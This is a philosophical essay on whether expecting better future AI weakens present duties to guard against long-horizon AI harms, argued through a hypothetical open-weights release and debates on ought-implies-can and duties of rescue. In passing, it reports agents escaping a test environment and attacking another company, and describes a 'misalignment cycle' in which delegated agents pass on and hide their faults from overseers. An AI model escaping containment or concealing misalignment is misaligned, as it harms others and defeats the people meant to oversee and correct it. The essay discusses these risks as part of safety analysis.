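# Does expected future AI capability reduce present duties to guard against long-horizon AI harms?

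## The argument that future AI will deal with the harm

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) quickly follow the act that causes them, as when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice. A *long-horizon harm* is one whose main effects come years or generations after the act that risks it. For example, a company might publish a system today, and the worst uses of it might begin only after many more people have learned how to exploit it. People can often lower the chance of such a harm in advance by testing a system for longer, restricting who may use it or holding it back, but each of these requires giving something up. AI is also improving so quickly that many of the people who build it expect later systems to do much of the work of making AI safe. Does someone who expects that help have less of a duty to take precautions now?

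The case for answering yes runs as follows.

1. Later AI will be able to prevent, contain or repair the harm.
2. If people can deal with a harm later at lower cost, people now owe less precaution against it.
3. So people now owe less precaution against this harm.

Whatever people expect future AI to provide here is the *remedy*. *Deferral* means leaving a precaution undone now because one expects a remedy later.

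Evidence about AI can support or undermine premise 1, which is a forecast, but it cannot establish premise 2, which is a moral claim. Premise 2 still has some support from common sense. Most people would agree that a town need not build a flood barrier today if it could build the same barrier for a tenth of the price before the next flood.

As stated, the argument has a gap. Premise 1 concerns what later AI will be *able* to do, while premise 2 requires that dealing with the harm later take fewer resources than dealing with it now. A remedy might exist but take more resources than the precaution would have, or it might go unused. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise 1, that later AI will in fact deal with the harm and will use fewer resources than people would now, which requires forecasting considerably more than AI's capabilities.

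### Who relies on it

Some people who expect *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, hold a version of the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common view in this group that the future depends entirely on *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and otherwise people use the aligned AI to solve their other problems.

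MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, but they consider an objection with the same practical conclusion. According to this objection, many of the dangers they list will arise only after superintelligence exists. If it is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and the other dangers will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to address them. Either way, there is no benefit in preparing now for anything except alignment.

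*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some kinds of work. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, as the paper supposes, then extra funding for manual searches today makes a difference only until the better tools arrive. The paper rejects the argument in other cases, because the harm may occur, or the chance to act may pass, before AI can help.

Even on the sceptic's view in this exchange, one large job remains for the present, because somebody has to align the superintelligence before it can help with anything. AI companies plan to hand much of that job to AI as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticises one such plan, which has three steps. Developers first build AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that can run alignment experiments. They then use these agents to gather evidence that each new generation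 of agents is safe, automating more of the research as they go. Once agents outperform humans at every relevant task, the developers give them primary responsibility for the research. The paper argues that this kind of evidence could persuade researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave the reasoning behind such plans in a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*. Leike grants that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, because people could no longer follow what it does. But on this account, they need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. Human researchers can still read and check the work of a system at that level, and if humans could have found out how to align superintelligence, so can the system.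 The present task is therefore to build that AI and make it trustworthy, leaving the hardest part of the problem to it. Leike calls that part unsolved and offers no guarantee that it will go well.

In its September 2026 progress report, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says it already has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One reason it gives is that automated research "could help us solve alignment" and build defences against increasingly capable AI.

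The company's chief scientist comes closer still to premise 1. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Researchers also lack a satisfactory theory of how AI systems carry what they learned in training into new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, objected that this is circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That objection seems a little too quick, because a newer system can guard against an older or a hostile one. But somebody has to align each new defensive system too.

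Anthropic's plan is more tentative. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts by asking whether language models could help align themselves. After a first experiment, the company cautioned that its models were not yet general-purpose alignment scientists. By August, Anthropic thought that automating part of alignment training could soon become practical, and it planned to study this on production-grade models.

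Google DeepMind's position is somewhat different. According to The Decoder, in 2025 it regarded automated alignment research as a supporting tool and contrasted this with OpenAI's approach, which made such research the focus. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, written on behalf of DeepMind's safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still refer readers to a 2025 paper for the team's overall vision.

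*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, says that leading companies expect AI agents to run AI research with no human in the loop at some point in 2027 or 2028. It also says that AI led 26 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Premise 1 is close to a working assumption at some of the leading companies. But none of them has stated the conclusion that it owes less care in the meantime, and their public statements tend to favour caution. Pachocki warns against treating the need for defences as an "excuse for recklessness" and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capability. It paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its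 agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safeguards that the company expects mostly to have in place by the time its AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. A company could still act on the conclusion without stating it, by spending less on a safeguard because it expects better tools later.

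People also cannot hand all alignment work over to future AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) points out that if AI does all the later alignment research, creating that AI is the last alignment work humans do. This plan may leave people now with less to do, but it makes the remaining work more important.

### The moral terms

Premise 2 is about what people owe. A *duty* is something that morality requires of a person or an organisation, whether or not it suits them. Most duties are *pro tanto*, which means that they have real weight but other duties can outweigh them. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital. The promise still counted, so the friend deserves a call and an apology.

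The *stringency* of a duty is how much it takes to outweigh it. A modest emergency can outweigh a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but almost nothing outweighs the duty not to poison a well. A *directed duty* is owed to a particular person, who is wronged if it is broken. Breaking the lunch promise wrongs the friend left waiting at the restaurant, but not the other diners. A duty to give to charity is not directed in this way. A person who never gives may be failing in that duty, but no particular charity can claim that it was owed the money.

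These distinctions already give some reason to doubt premise 2. "Owing less" might mean anything from having a less stringent duty to having lost the means of fulfilling one, and the premise looks most obvious when the meaning is left unspecified.

*Longtermism*, which also comes up often in this debate, is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, chiefly because so many people may live then. It gives long-horizon harms more moral weight, but it does not settle whether to defer action on them. A longtermist who looks only at outcomes may favour waiting if later people with better tools would protect the future more effectively, or may refuse to wait because an early mistake could last for a very long time. People who reject longtermism face the question too, since on ordinary moral grounds a company can owe care to people who will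 be alive in six years.

### Three kinds of harm

The harms for which people expect a future remedy differ, and the differences bear on premise 1.

The first is loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues use this term for cases in which people can no longer control an AI system or what it does to the world, whether for a while or for good. It can build up slowly. Suppose a company hands its research to agents that it wrongly believes are aligned. Those agents help train and test their successors, so they could pass on their own faults and hide them from the people in charge. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation is more capable than the last and inherits its misalignment. The early decision to delegate creates the risk, but the main harm may come several generations later, and the AI that people were counting on to fix it would come from the same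 process.

Power can also become entrenched. During a period of rapid progress, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or a company. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a later, better AI may not help restore the balance, most obviously because the group controls it. Such a regime would also not need to rely on human officials and soldiers, who can change their minds. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it could keep a copy of one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, in which case the harm may persist because the technology works exactly as its owners intend.

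The third kind is misuse of a system that nobody can recall. An AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers set by training. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch how customers use the model, refuse requests and shut it down. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it and train it further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) that once published models can support capable agents, the power to control those agents through company platforms "drops to zero". Further training can also undo good behaviour. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike remarks that it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Anthropic's model, Claude, that was just as capable. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, but publishing a model's weights would give strangers the same opportunity.

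### The release case

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a capable model it has trained. The developer's own tests show that malicious users could adapt the model to help them do serious damage, most of it some years after the release, as more groups acquire the skill and computers to exploit it. A safeguard would make this much harder, but it would cost money and delay the release. The developer could not add it later to copies that other people already hold. The staff, who are sincere and well informed, expect that in six years AI will neutralise the misuse for less than the safeguard costs today, so they propose to release the model without it.

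This proposal has some merit. If the staff are right, the safeguard mostly provides protection that later people will have anyway, and the money could go to something more useful, possibly to building the later defence. But the company cannot undo the release, and the staff are only predicting that a remedy will come. The company would also keep the savings, while the misuse would harm the *future bearers* of the risk, many of them not yet born, who have had no say in the decision. The right answer may well depend on how sure the staff are, how bad the misuse would be and how much the safeguard costs, none of which has been specified so far.

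To judge the developer, or anyone else who reasons this way, a reader can first ask which duty is at issue, and whether the forecast weakens that duty or only affects the developer's ability to fulfil it. The reader can then ask who bears the risk during the wait, whether the remedy can arrive in time, and whether people will be able to use it. The last question is how much of the precaution the developer may leave for later.

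## A weaker duty or a lesser ability to fulfil it

Someone who says that people now "owe less" precaution might mean any of four things:

- They have no duty to take the precaution.
- They have a duty, but a less stringent one, so a smaller cost is enough to outweigh it.
- Their duty is as stringent as before, but a different act now fulfils it.
- Their duty is unchanged and they break it, but they have an *excuse*, meaning a fact that removes or lessens blame for breaking a duty without removing the duty.

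Suppose Maria has promised to water a neighbour's garden on Saturday. If the neighbour tells her not to bother, she no longer has the duty and can forget about the garden. If the forecast gives a good chance of rain on Sunday, she still has the duty, but a smaller inconvenience would justify staying at home. If she sends her brother with the hose, she fulfils the duty in another way. If she sincerely mistakes the day, she breaks her promise but has an excuse.

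The burden of a precaution can outweigh a duty to take it, so one way to test whether the duty exists is to imagine that the precaution is no burden. Suppose the developer in the release case could add the safeguard for free and without delay. If the developer had no duty, its staff would be free to leave the safeguard out on a whim. Few people would accept that, because malicious users might do damage before the six years are up and the staff might be wrong about the remedy. The developer therefore has a duty, and would lack one only if the safeguard protected nobody, for instance because a remedy was already in place wherever anyone might misuse the model.

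The forecast makes this duty less stringent if it lowers the cost that would justify leaving the safeguard out. For example, if a company that expected no remedy should be willing to pay up to £10 million for the safeguard, but a company with the staff's forecast only £4 million, the forecast has weakened the duty. It probably does weaken the duty somewhat, since the safeguard prevents less harm if something else will stop the misuse after six years. How much depends on how likely the remedy is and how much damage comes before it. The comparison also has to keep everything else the same. If the developer is running out of money, the cost of the safeguard may outweigh the duty more easily, but the duty itself is as stringent as it was.

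A developer who claims that a different act now fulfils the duty must name that act and accept that it would be at fault for not doing it. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) describes a borrower who has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine in the morning but has lost it in a distant country. At half past eight the borrower gets the chance to buy the only other copy at an affordable price, and the friend would hardly mind getting that copy instead. The borrower plainly ought to buy the second copy and hand it over.

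The staff's proposal contains nothing like the second copy yet. The money they save could go towards the later defence, but if the company may spend it on something else without fault, it has not found another way to fulfil its duty. Even a firm commitment to fund that defence would not help people harmed by the misuse in the fourth year.

A fact that only excuses an act would not have justified it beforehand. Suppose six years pass and no remedy arrives. Other people may blame the staff less because they were sincere and well informed, but before the release the staff cannot count their own sincerity as a reason to leave the safeguard out. Even afterwards, their excuse would be fairly weak, because they knew they were relying on a prediction. By itself, then, the forecast supports only the claim that the duty is less stringent.

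### Whose ability is in question

People often defend deferral by appealing to ability instead. They argue that people in the future, with better AI, will be far more able to deal with the harm, so the job seems to belong to them.

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, defines ability as a relation between an agent, an outcome and some circumstances. An agent can bring about an outcome in certain circumstances if the agent can try to, and if the outcome would occur if the agent tried. On this definition, other people's powers are part of the agent's circumstances, and they reduce the agent's own power only if they get in the way. A first-aider can press on a wound just as well when a surgeon is on the way. Similarly, today's developer is just as able to fit the safeguard even if later engineers could do it better. Their skill may mean that the safeguard prevents less harm, which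 bears on how stringent the duty is, and it also matters who created the danger those engineers would have to deal with.

Later people may also be less able than they seem. Vranas distinguishes *ability*, which consists of skills, physical capacities and knowledge, from *opportunity*, which is a situation that allows someone to use them. A strong chess player has the ability to beat a weaker one but cannot do so if the other refuses to play. Engineers in six years may have the skill to build a safeguard into the model but no opportunity to do so, because the copies will be on strangers' computers. The developer has both today. After the release, people will have to do a different and possibly harder job, such as protecting everything that malicious users might attack with the model's help.

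People today cannot prevent some distant harms. The developer, for example, cannot guarantee that nobody will ever misuse its model, with or without the safeguard. Whether this cancels its duty depends on the kind of constraint it faces. Gilabert separates *hard* constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from *soft* ones, such as economic and political conditions. A supposed duty has no force if it conflicts with a hard constraint, but a soft constraint only makes success less likely, which might weaken the duty but does not cancel it.

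Even a very small chance of success can leave an obligation to try. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill a parent's son unless the parent draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt. We wouldn't say the parent is able to draw that card, but the parent obviously ought to try. The developer has a much better chance of success, since its safeguard would make misuse a good deal harder. Because it can lower the risk but cannot guarantee safety, its duty is only to lower the risk.

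People may also become less able to guard against these harms. A company might lose the ability to check its own AI agents long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Someone who must sign a contract by Friday but will be under anaesthetic from Thursday should sign it on Wednesday. The operation is no reason to think the contract matters less. Likewise, a company that expects to be unable to check its AI in three years has a reason to do the important checks, and set any limits that depend on them, while it still can.

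Expecting AI to improve faster strengthens the case for acting early, because people may sooner lose the ability to tell whether a remedy is sound. People also give this forecast as a reason for waiting, because a remedy may come sooner.

### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Many philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The principle seems fair, but it raises the worry that a company could escape its duties by making itself unable to fulfil them.

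Vranas defends a precise version. If someone has a pro tanto duty at a given time to do something, then that person has, at that same time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. The argument has three steps:

1. If someone has a duty to do something, that person has a reason to do it.
2. If someone has a reason to do something, doing it is one of that person's potential actions.
3. A person's potential actions are those that the person has the ability and opportunity to perform.

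It follows that nobody has a duty without the ability and opportunity to fulfil it. Few people would dispute the first step, and the third is true by definition. Vranas defends the second by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief, which are always reasons for some potential belief. He admits that this step may be more controversial than the principle it supports.

In Vranas's broad sense of "can", people can do things that they are unable to bring themselves to do, such as reaching into a cesspool to retrieve a wallet, and even things that would kill them. A developer who says that it "cannot" delay a release while its competitors press ahead is therefore usually describing what it would lose by delaying. That loss might outweigh its duty, but it does not show that the developer has no duty.

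Critics of the principle point to people who make themselves unable to do what they ought to do. Vranas opens with a student who went to the cinema the night before a paper was due. Three minutes before the deadline, the student argues that nobody could write the paper in the time left, so there is no longer a duty to hand it in. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has pressed this objection with similar cases, one of which Bassford adapts in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*. Savanna promises at one o'clock to meet Emma for dinner at six, then goes to a film that ends at half past five, an hour's drive from the restaurant. At a quarter to six, Emma might naturally say that Savanna ought to be there by six, even if she knows where Savanna is. If Emma is right, Savanna ought to do something that she no longer can. Sinnott-Armstrong himself holds that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation,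 much as asking someone to pass the salt suggests that they can reach it.

Vranas replies that a duty expires as soon as the person becomes unable to fulfil it, but that in such cases the person has already done wrong by then. Suppose a man has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine o'clock and boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. Until he boards, he can still get to the wedding, so he has a duty to avoid anything that would make him miss it, and he breaks that duty by boarding. This explains why he would be to blame for boarding even if the woman cancelled the wedding immediately afterwards. Once he has boarded, new duties that he can fulfil replace the old one, beginning with a duty to apologise.

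Both sides agree that the original duty ends at some point, since at one minute past nine nobody can have a duty to arrive by nine. They disagree about whether it ends at nine or when the man boards the plane. This hardly matters for most practical purposes, because on either view the developer cannot escape responsibility by making itself unable to fulfil its duty. Once it has published the weights, it cannot add the safeguard to other people's copies, so on Vranas's account it no longer has a duty to do so. But unless something outweighed that duty, the developer broke it by publishing, and it now has other duties, such as warning likely victims and helping to pay for their defence. Someone who sides with Sinnott-Armstrong can say that the original duty continues as well.

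Bassford proposes, as a compromise, that a person with a duty must either be able to fulfil it now or have been able to when it began. This handles the case of Savanna, who was able to meet Emma when she made her promise. The case of Margo is harder, because she deliberately leaves her wallet at home before ordering a coffee and so cannot pay for it when she orders or later. Bassford replies that Margo has only a *prima facie* duty to pay, meaning that paying is not what she ought to do all things considered, though breaking such a duty can still be a serious wrong. It seems simpler to say, in the spirit of Vranas's reply, that she did wrong by ordering a coffee that she had made sure she could not pay for. A company that starts a dangerous project without ever employing anyone who could make it safe is in much the same position.

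The two sides may also be using the word "ought" differently. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, distinguishes three uses. When people use "ought" to decide what to do, it implies "can", because there is no point in deliberating about the impossible. It does not imply "can" when they use it to describe an ideal, so a woman on a beach who cannot get past the sharks to a drowning man may still truly say that she ought to save him. When people use "ought" to assign blame, inability excuses someone unless they are to blame for it.

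There is some evidence that ordinary speakers follow this last pattern. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants read about Adams, who promises to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one story Adams leaves in time, but his car breaks down. In the other he decides that he does not want to go, and stays at home until 11.45. Participants were asked whether, at 11.45, it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68 per cent denied it when the car had broken down, while 60 per cent agreed with it when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. In a follow-up, judgements about what someone ought to do correlated with judgements about blame, but not significantly with judgements about what the person could do.

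Henne and colleagues conclude that "ought" does not imply "can" as a matter of meaning. Their results count against the view that all competent speakers use "ought" to imply "can". But the participants may have been using "ought" to blame Adams, as Bradley's account would predict, and a survey of how people talk cannot settle what they are obligated to do. The pattern is also not entirely consistent. In an experiment by Buckwalter and Turri, 80 per cent of participants said that a man who had promised to collect a friend from the airport was still obligated to do so although he was physically unable to.

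In the release case, the staff are using "ought" to decide what to do, and they are deciding before the release, when they can still fit the safeguard. So even if "ought" implies "can", that principle does not excuse them from fitting it.

### Duties to gain or keep an ability

A company might be unable to build a safeguard today, perhaps because none of its employees knows how. If "ought" implies "can", it has no duty to build it today. But it could hire someone who knows how and wait to release the model until that person has finished.

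Persson and Hedlund, who apply principles from climate ethics to the question of who is responsible for guiding AI, accept that nobody can be responsible for doing what they are unable to do. This seems to mean that people with little knowledge or power have little responsibility. But Persson and Hedlund argue that if there are independent moral reasons for someone to take on more responsibility, that person may have a duty to become more able, and other people may have a duty to help.

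Without such an independent reason, the argument would imply too many duties, because there is almost no limit to the useful things that people could learn to do. Persson and Hedlund deny that people in general ought to do whatever they can. But the developer has an obvious independent reason, since it is about to create the danger. Persson and Hedlund suggest that those who create risks from AI may deserve a greater share of the responsibility for guiding it.

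Gilabert calls duties to expand one's abilities *dynamic duties*. They apply when the obstacle is a soft constraint, one that people can change over time, such as a lack of money or political support. A government with too few inspectors to check AI companies, for instance, might have a dynamic duty to train more, in which case the shortage would not excuse it indefinitely.

The man who flew to Seattle also had a duty to *keep* an ability, and such duties become more important as companies automate their work. A company that lets AI agents do all its safety checks may, after a few years, have no staff who can do them. It could avoid this by keeping some people in practice, which would probably cost less than training a new team after something has gone wrong.

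A duty to gain an ability matters particularly when a company makes a conditional promise. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, considers someone whose only obligation is to vaccinate another person tomorrow *if* he synthesises a vaccine today. He could leave the vaccine unmade and do nothing wrong. The same is true of a developer whose only obligation is a promise to use later AI against the misuse if it has suitable AI by then. The promise protects nobody unless the developer also has a duty to help make the later defence possible.

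According to Persson and Hedlund, responsibility should come with influence. It would be unreasonable for the members of an association to make its board responsible for the finances while forbidding it to make financial decisions. Persson and Hedlund are mainly concerned with people alive today who have little say over AI, but their point seems to apply even more strongly to later generations. If the developer defers, later people have to stop the misuse but have no influence over the release. The developer can at least help them, for example by keeping good records of how it trained the model and what weaknesses it found.

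The same paper warns that giving responsibility to whoever is most able, though it may be effective, gives more influence to those who already have a great deal. If the companies with the best AI are made responsible for repairing the harms of earlier AI, everyone else will depend on them more.

### What one could do later and what one will do

The staff could improve their proposal by adding a second part. The company would still release the model without the safeguard now, but it would spend the savings on building a defence over the next six years. Suppose the company can do both. Does it matter whether it actually will?

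Philosophers have argued about questions of this form since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the standard case. Someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a student's paper, which the student will soon present as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but does not write the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to agree and write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to write it. Should she agree?

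*Possibilists* think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. *Actualists* think she should decline, because they compare what would actually happen in each case, and the student would be better off if she declined. Both sides can accept that she is able to write the review. They disagree about whether her own future failure should count when she decides what to do now.

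The developer's choice has the same structure if we assume, generously to the staff, that a release followed by a defence would be the best outcome.

| Outcome | Professor Procrastinate | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and writes the review | Releases without the safeguard and later builds the defence |
| Second best | Declines | Fits the safeguard before the release |
| Worst | Agrees and does not write the review | Releases without the safeguard and never builds the defence |

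Now suppose that the company would lose interest in the defence after releasing the model. Actualists would tell it to fit the safeguard, while possibilists would tell it to release the model without the safeguard and build the defence, because it can do both. Someone who defends deferral by saying "we can always fix it later" is reasoning like a possibilist.

Possibilism is uncomfortable when the stakes are high because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can imply that people ought to take a step that would lead to the worst outcome available to them, however terrible. Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought, unconditionally, to agree and write the review, but given that she will not write it, she ought to decline. This reply may save the theory, but it does not help the staff much, because it implies that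 the company ought to fit the safeguard, given that it will not build the defence.

Actualists also face a problem, because their view seems to let people escape obligations through bad character. On their view, Procrastinate has no obligation to help her student in the best way, simply because she is the kind of person who would not do it. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill the one. A careless company might similarly argue that it ought not to fit the safeguard, because it would do the job so badly that it would only give users false confidence. Most people would say that the company ought to fit the safeguard properly.

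Possibilism can also be too lenient. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight reading moral philosophy or playing video games, but will give it only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play the games because he could still give tomorrow. Similarly, a company might be able to build the defence without setting up a team for it this year, but be certain to forget the defence unless it sets one up. Actualism would require the company to set up the team, which seems the better answer.

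Some philosophers seek a middle position. *Securitists* count only those courses of action that a person can make sure of now. If Procrastinate would fail to write the review whatever she resolved today, then agreeing and writing it is not one of her options. Timmerman, who defends hybridism, allows for a separate, practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. It may require someone to do a wrong act now to avoid doing something even worse later.

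These discussions usually assume that there is a fact about what a person would do. In practice people have to rely on probabilities, even about themselves. Gilabert describes Celeste, the gifted leader of a political party who has held the post for a very long time. At her best she would do more for social justice than her likely successor, Delia, but she has good reason to fear that power will corrupt her. Gilabert sees some force both in the view that she should stay and in the view that she should step down. Celeste could resist corruption, so it seems wrong to excuse her from staying, but it also seems irresponsible for her to ignore how likely she is to fail. Even if she ought to step down, she still has other duties, such as seeking help to strengthen her resolve and working to change the party's rules to reduce the incentives for corruption.

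The staff should judge their company as honestly as Celeste judges herself. They may sincerely intend to build the defence, but they might not be there to do it. In six years the company may have different managers and owners, and may have spent the savings on something else.

Even if possibilism were true, it would not help the staff with this. It requires each agent to choose the best series of acts that *that agent* can perform, so Procrastinate cannot count on a review that a colleague could write but will not. A large part of the later defence would depend on other people, including governments, rival companies and whoever runs the computers that need protection, so the staff have to estimate what those people will actually do. The staff have more control over their own company's part, especially before the release, when they could still pay for some of the defence in advance.

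## Creating a risk and failing to protect people from it

How far someone may rely on others to deal with a danger depends on whether that person creates the danger or only fails to protect people from it.

Suppose a stranger has fallen into a pond and a lifeguard is certain to reach them in time. A passer-by who could also swim out doesn't have to. Now suppose someone poisons a village well, expecting a chemist to invent an antidote before anybody becomes seriously ill. Most people would say the poisoner acts wrongly, however good the chemist is.

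Creating a danger matters in its own right, apart from how reliable the rescue is. So the difference between the well and the pond isn't only that the lifeguard is already at work while the antidote doesn't exist yet. Pushing the stranger into the pond in front of the same lifeguard would also have been wrong, although the rescue would have been just as certain. Suppose instead that a traveller finds a well that somebody else has poisoned, and knows that a doctor is about to arrive with enough antidote for the whole village. After warning people not to drink, the traveller could leave the rest to the doctor.

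The passer-by has a duty to help get the stranger out of the water, and if the lifeguard does that, nothing remains to be done. A duty not to push people into ponds concerns each person's own conduct, so nobody else can fulfil it for them. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* describes a similar contrast in the work of the philosopher Liam Murphy, who holds that each individual has a duty not to harm others, while a duty to rescue falls collectively on everyone in a position to help.

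Common-law judges have long drawn a similar line. They generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger because they distinguish inflicting harm from failing to prevent it, as Weinrib explained in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980). American judges make some exceptions, including one for people who created the risk, even innocently, according to Life of the Law's *Wait, What?* (2013). The general rule is more lenient than ordinary morality, since most people would condemn a passer-by who let a child drown to keep a suit clean. But the exception fits the moral difference between that passer-by and someone who pushed the child in.

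The developer in the release case, like the poisoner, has a duty not to create a danger, though the benefits of the release could outweigh this duty. The developer might object that it only publishes a model, that other people decide to misuse it, and that leaving out a safeguard is an omission. But the omission is part of releasing the model, just as a driver's failure to brake is part of driving, and nobody would call that failure declining to rescue a pedestrian. The malicious users will be at fault too, probably more so than the developer. Still, a pest-control firm creates a danger if it leaves an open drum of poison beside the well after hearing that someone in the village has threatened to use it, and the developer has had a similar warning from its own tests.

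### When another rescuer is enough

A bystander's duty to rescue continues even when somebody else could do the job. The political philosopher David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, argues that it stays in full force until someone carries out the rescue or circumstances change materially, for example because a more competent rescuer has arrived. In one of Miller's cases, a swimmer is in trouble off a beach, and the lifeguard proposes to help after finishing a beer and a sandwich. The lifeguard is competent, close by and employed to rescue swimmers, but somebody else on the beach still ought to go in.

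A government that had no part in building the dangerous model is closer to the passer-by than to the poisoner, so it has more reason than the model's builder to take an expected remedy into account. If the remedy is nearly certain to arrive before anyone is harmed, the government may reasonably spend less on protection now. But in the release case, some of the damage comes before the remedy, which is itself only a forecast, so expecting it does not justify leaving people unprotected in the meantime.

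It also matters whose job the rescue is. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, imagines two adults beside a pond where two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save one child. One adult sees that the other could just manage to save both and does nothing, and the other saves both children. Finley argues that the idle adult still commits two wrongs, one against a child whom that adult had a duty to save and one against the other rescuer, who had to do more than a fair share. Finley calls the second wrong *burden dumping*. A passer-by who leaves a rescue to a willing lifeguard does not dump a burden, because the rescue is the lifeguard's job.

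The word "expect" can hide this difference because, as Finley points out, expecting people to do something can mean either predicting that they will do it or holding that they are morally required to. When the staff in the release case expect later people to neutralise the misuse, they are predicting it. It doesn't follow that the job belongs to later people, or that the developer is free to leave it to them.

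### Taking up the slack

People *take up the slack* when they do more than their fair share because others have done less. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a duty to do so. *Taking up the slack* (Miller 2013) considers cases in which several parties could avert a harm by acting together, and each knows its fair share of the work, but some shirk. Examples include rescues, fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

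Miller thinks justice does not require the others to make up the difference. Suppose Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it. Each owes half the repair bill, and if Ben refuses to pay, Charles still owes only his own half. Similarly, suppose five people need rescuing and five swimmers could each save one, but four of the swimmers walk away. Miller holds that the fifth swimmer, after saving one person, has a very strong reason to save the others and may have a humanitarian duty to do so. But nobody may normally enforce such a duty, and the people left in the water can complain only about the four who walked away.

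Murphy goes further, arguing that people have only a collective duty of beneficence. Each person's fair share follows from that duty and does not grow when others fail to do theirs. Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise two objections. First, Murphy has to fix everyone's share at some moment, but any choice of moment is arbitrary if potential rescuers reach a pond at different times. Second, suppose ten adults each have a duty to save one of ten children, and one adult saves all ten without effort. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to save a child, even though no children were left in the water. It is more natural to say that people's duties depend on what remains to be done, so they can grow as well as shrink.

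Kugelberg and Stemplowska also answer Miller's point that the shirkers remain responsible for what they failed to do. They reply that we do not usually think we may refuse to help victims of wrongdoing because the wrongdoer should have treated them better. It is unfair that the remaining swimmer has to do more, but Finley agrees with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this does not weaken the duty to help. The unfairness counts against the shirkers, for instance by affecting what compensation they owe to those who did the work for them.

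When lives are at stake and helping is easy, Karnein and Stemplowska seem to have the better case, and Miller concedes much of it by recognizing a humanitarian duty. But neither side excuses the shirkers, so neither view helps the developer much. On Miller's view, later people may have no duty of justice to clean up what the developer should have prevented, so the developer is relying on their goodwill. Karnein and Stemplowska's view implies that later people may well have to clean it up, but that the developer treats them unfairly by leaving it to them.

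The argument does support some deferral by those whose only duty is to protect people from the risk. If that duty depends on what remains to be done, a charity that planned to pay for defences against misuse may spend the money elsewhere once somebody else has built them.

Companies might also excuse themselves by arguing that their restraint would make no difference, because competitors will release similar models anyway. Finley considers a case with the same structure, in which six children are drowning and three adults could each save two easily and three at most. The first adult saves three, while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones says that because Smith was unwilling to help, the first adult would have had to save three children even if Jones had saved three. Smith can say the same about Jones, so it seems that neither of them made the first adult save a third child.

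To answer this, Finley borrows an account of causation that the philosopher Alvin Goldman uses to explain why people should vote. A single vote rarely decides an election, but everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory. Similarly, Smith and Jones both contribute to the extra burden, although neither could have removed it alone. Finley is writing about people who fail to help, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to those who create the need for help. If five developers all publish dangerous models, each may be right that its own safeguard would hardly change what hospitals spend on defence, but all five have contributed to that spending.

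### Cleaning up after an earlier generation

Suppose a factory could discharge a chemical into a lake today that would start making people ill in forty years. The people living there by then will have a duty to clean the lake, if only for the sake of their children. Does their duty to clean it reduce the factory owners' duty not to pollute it?

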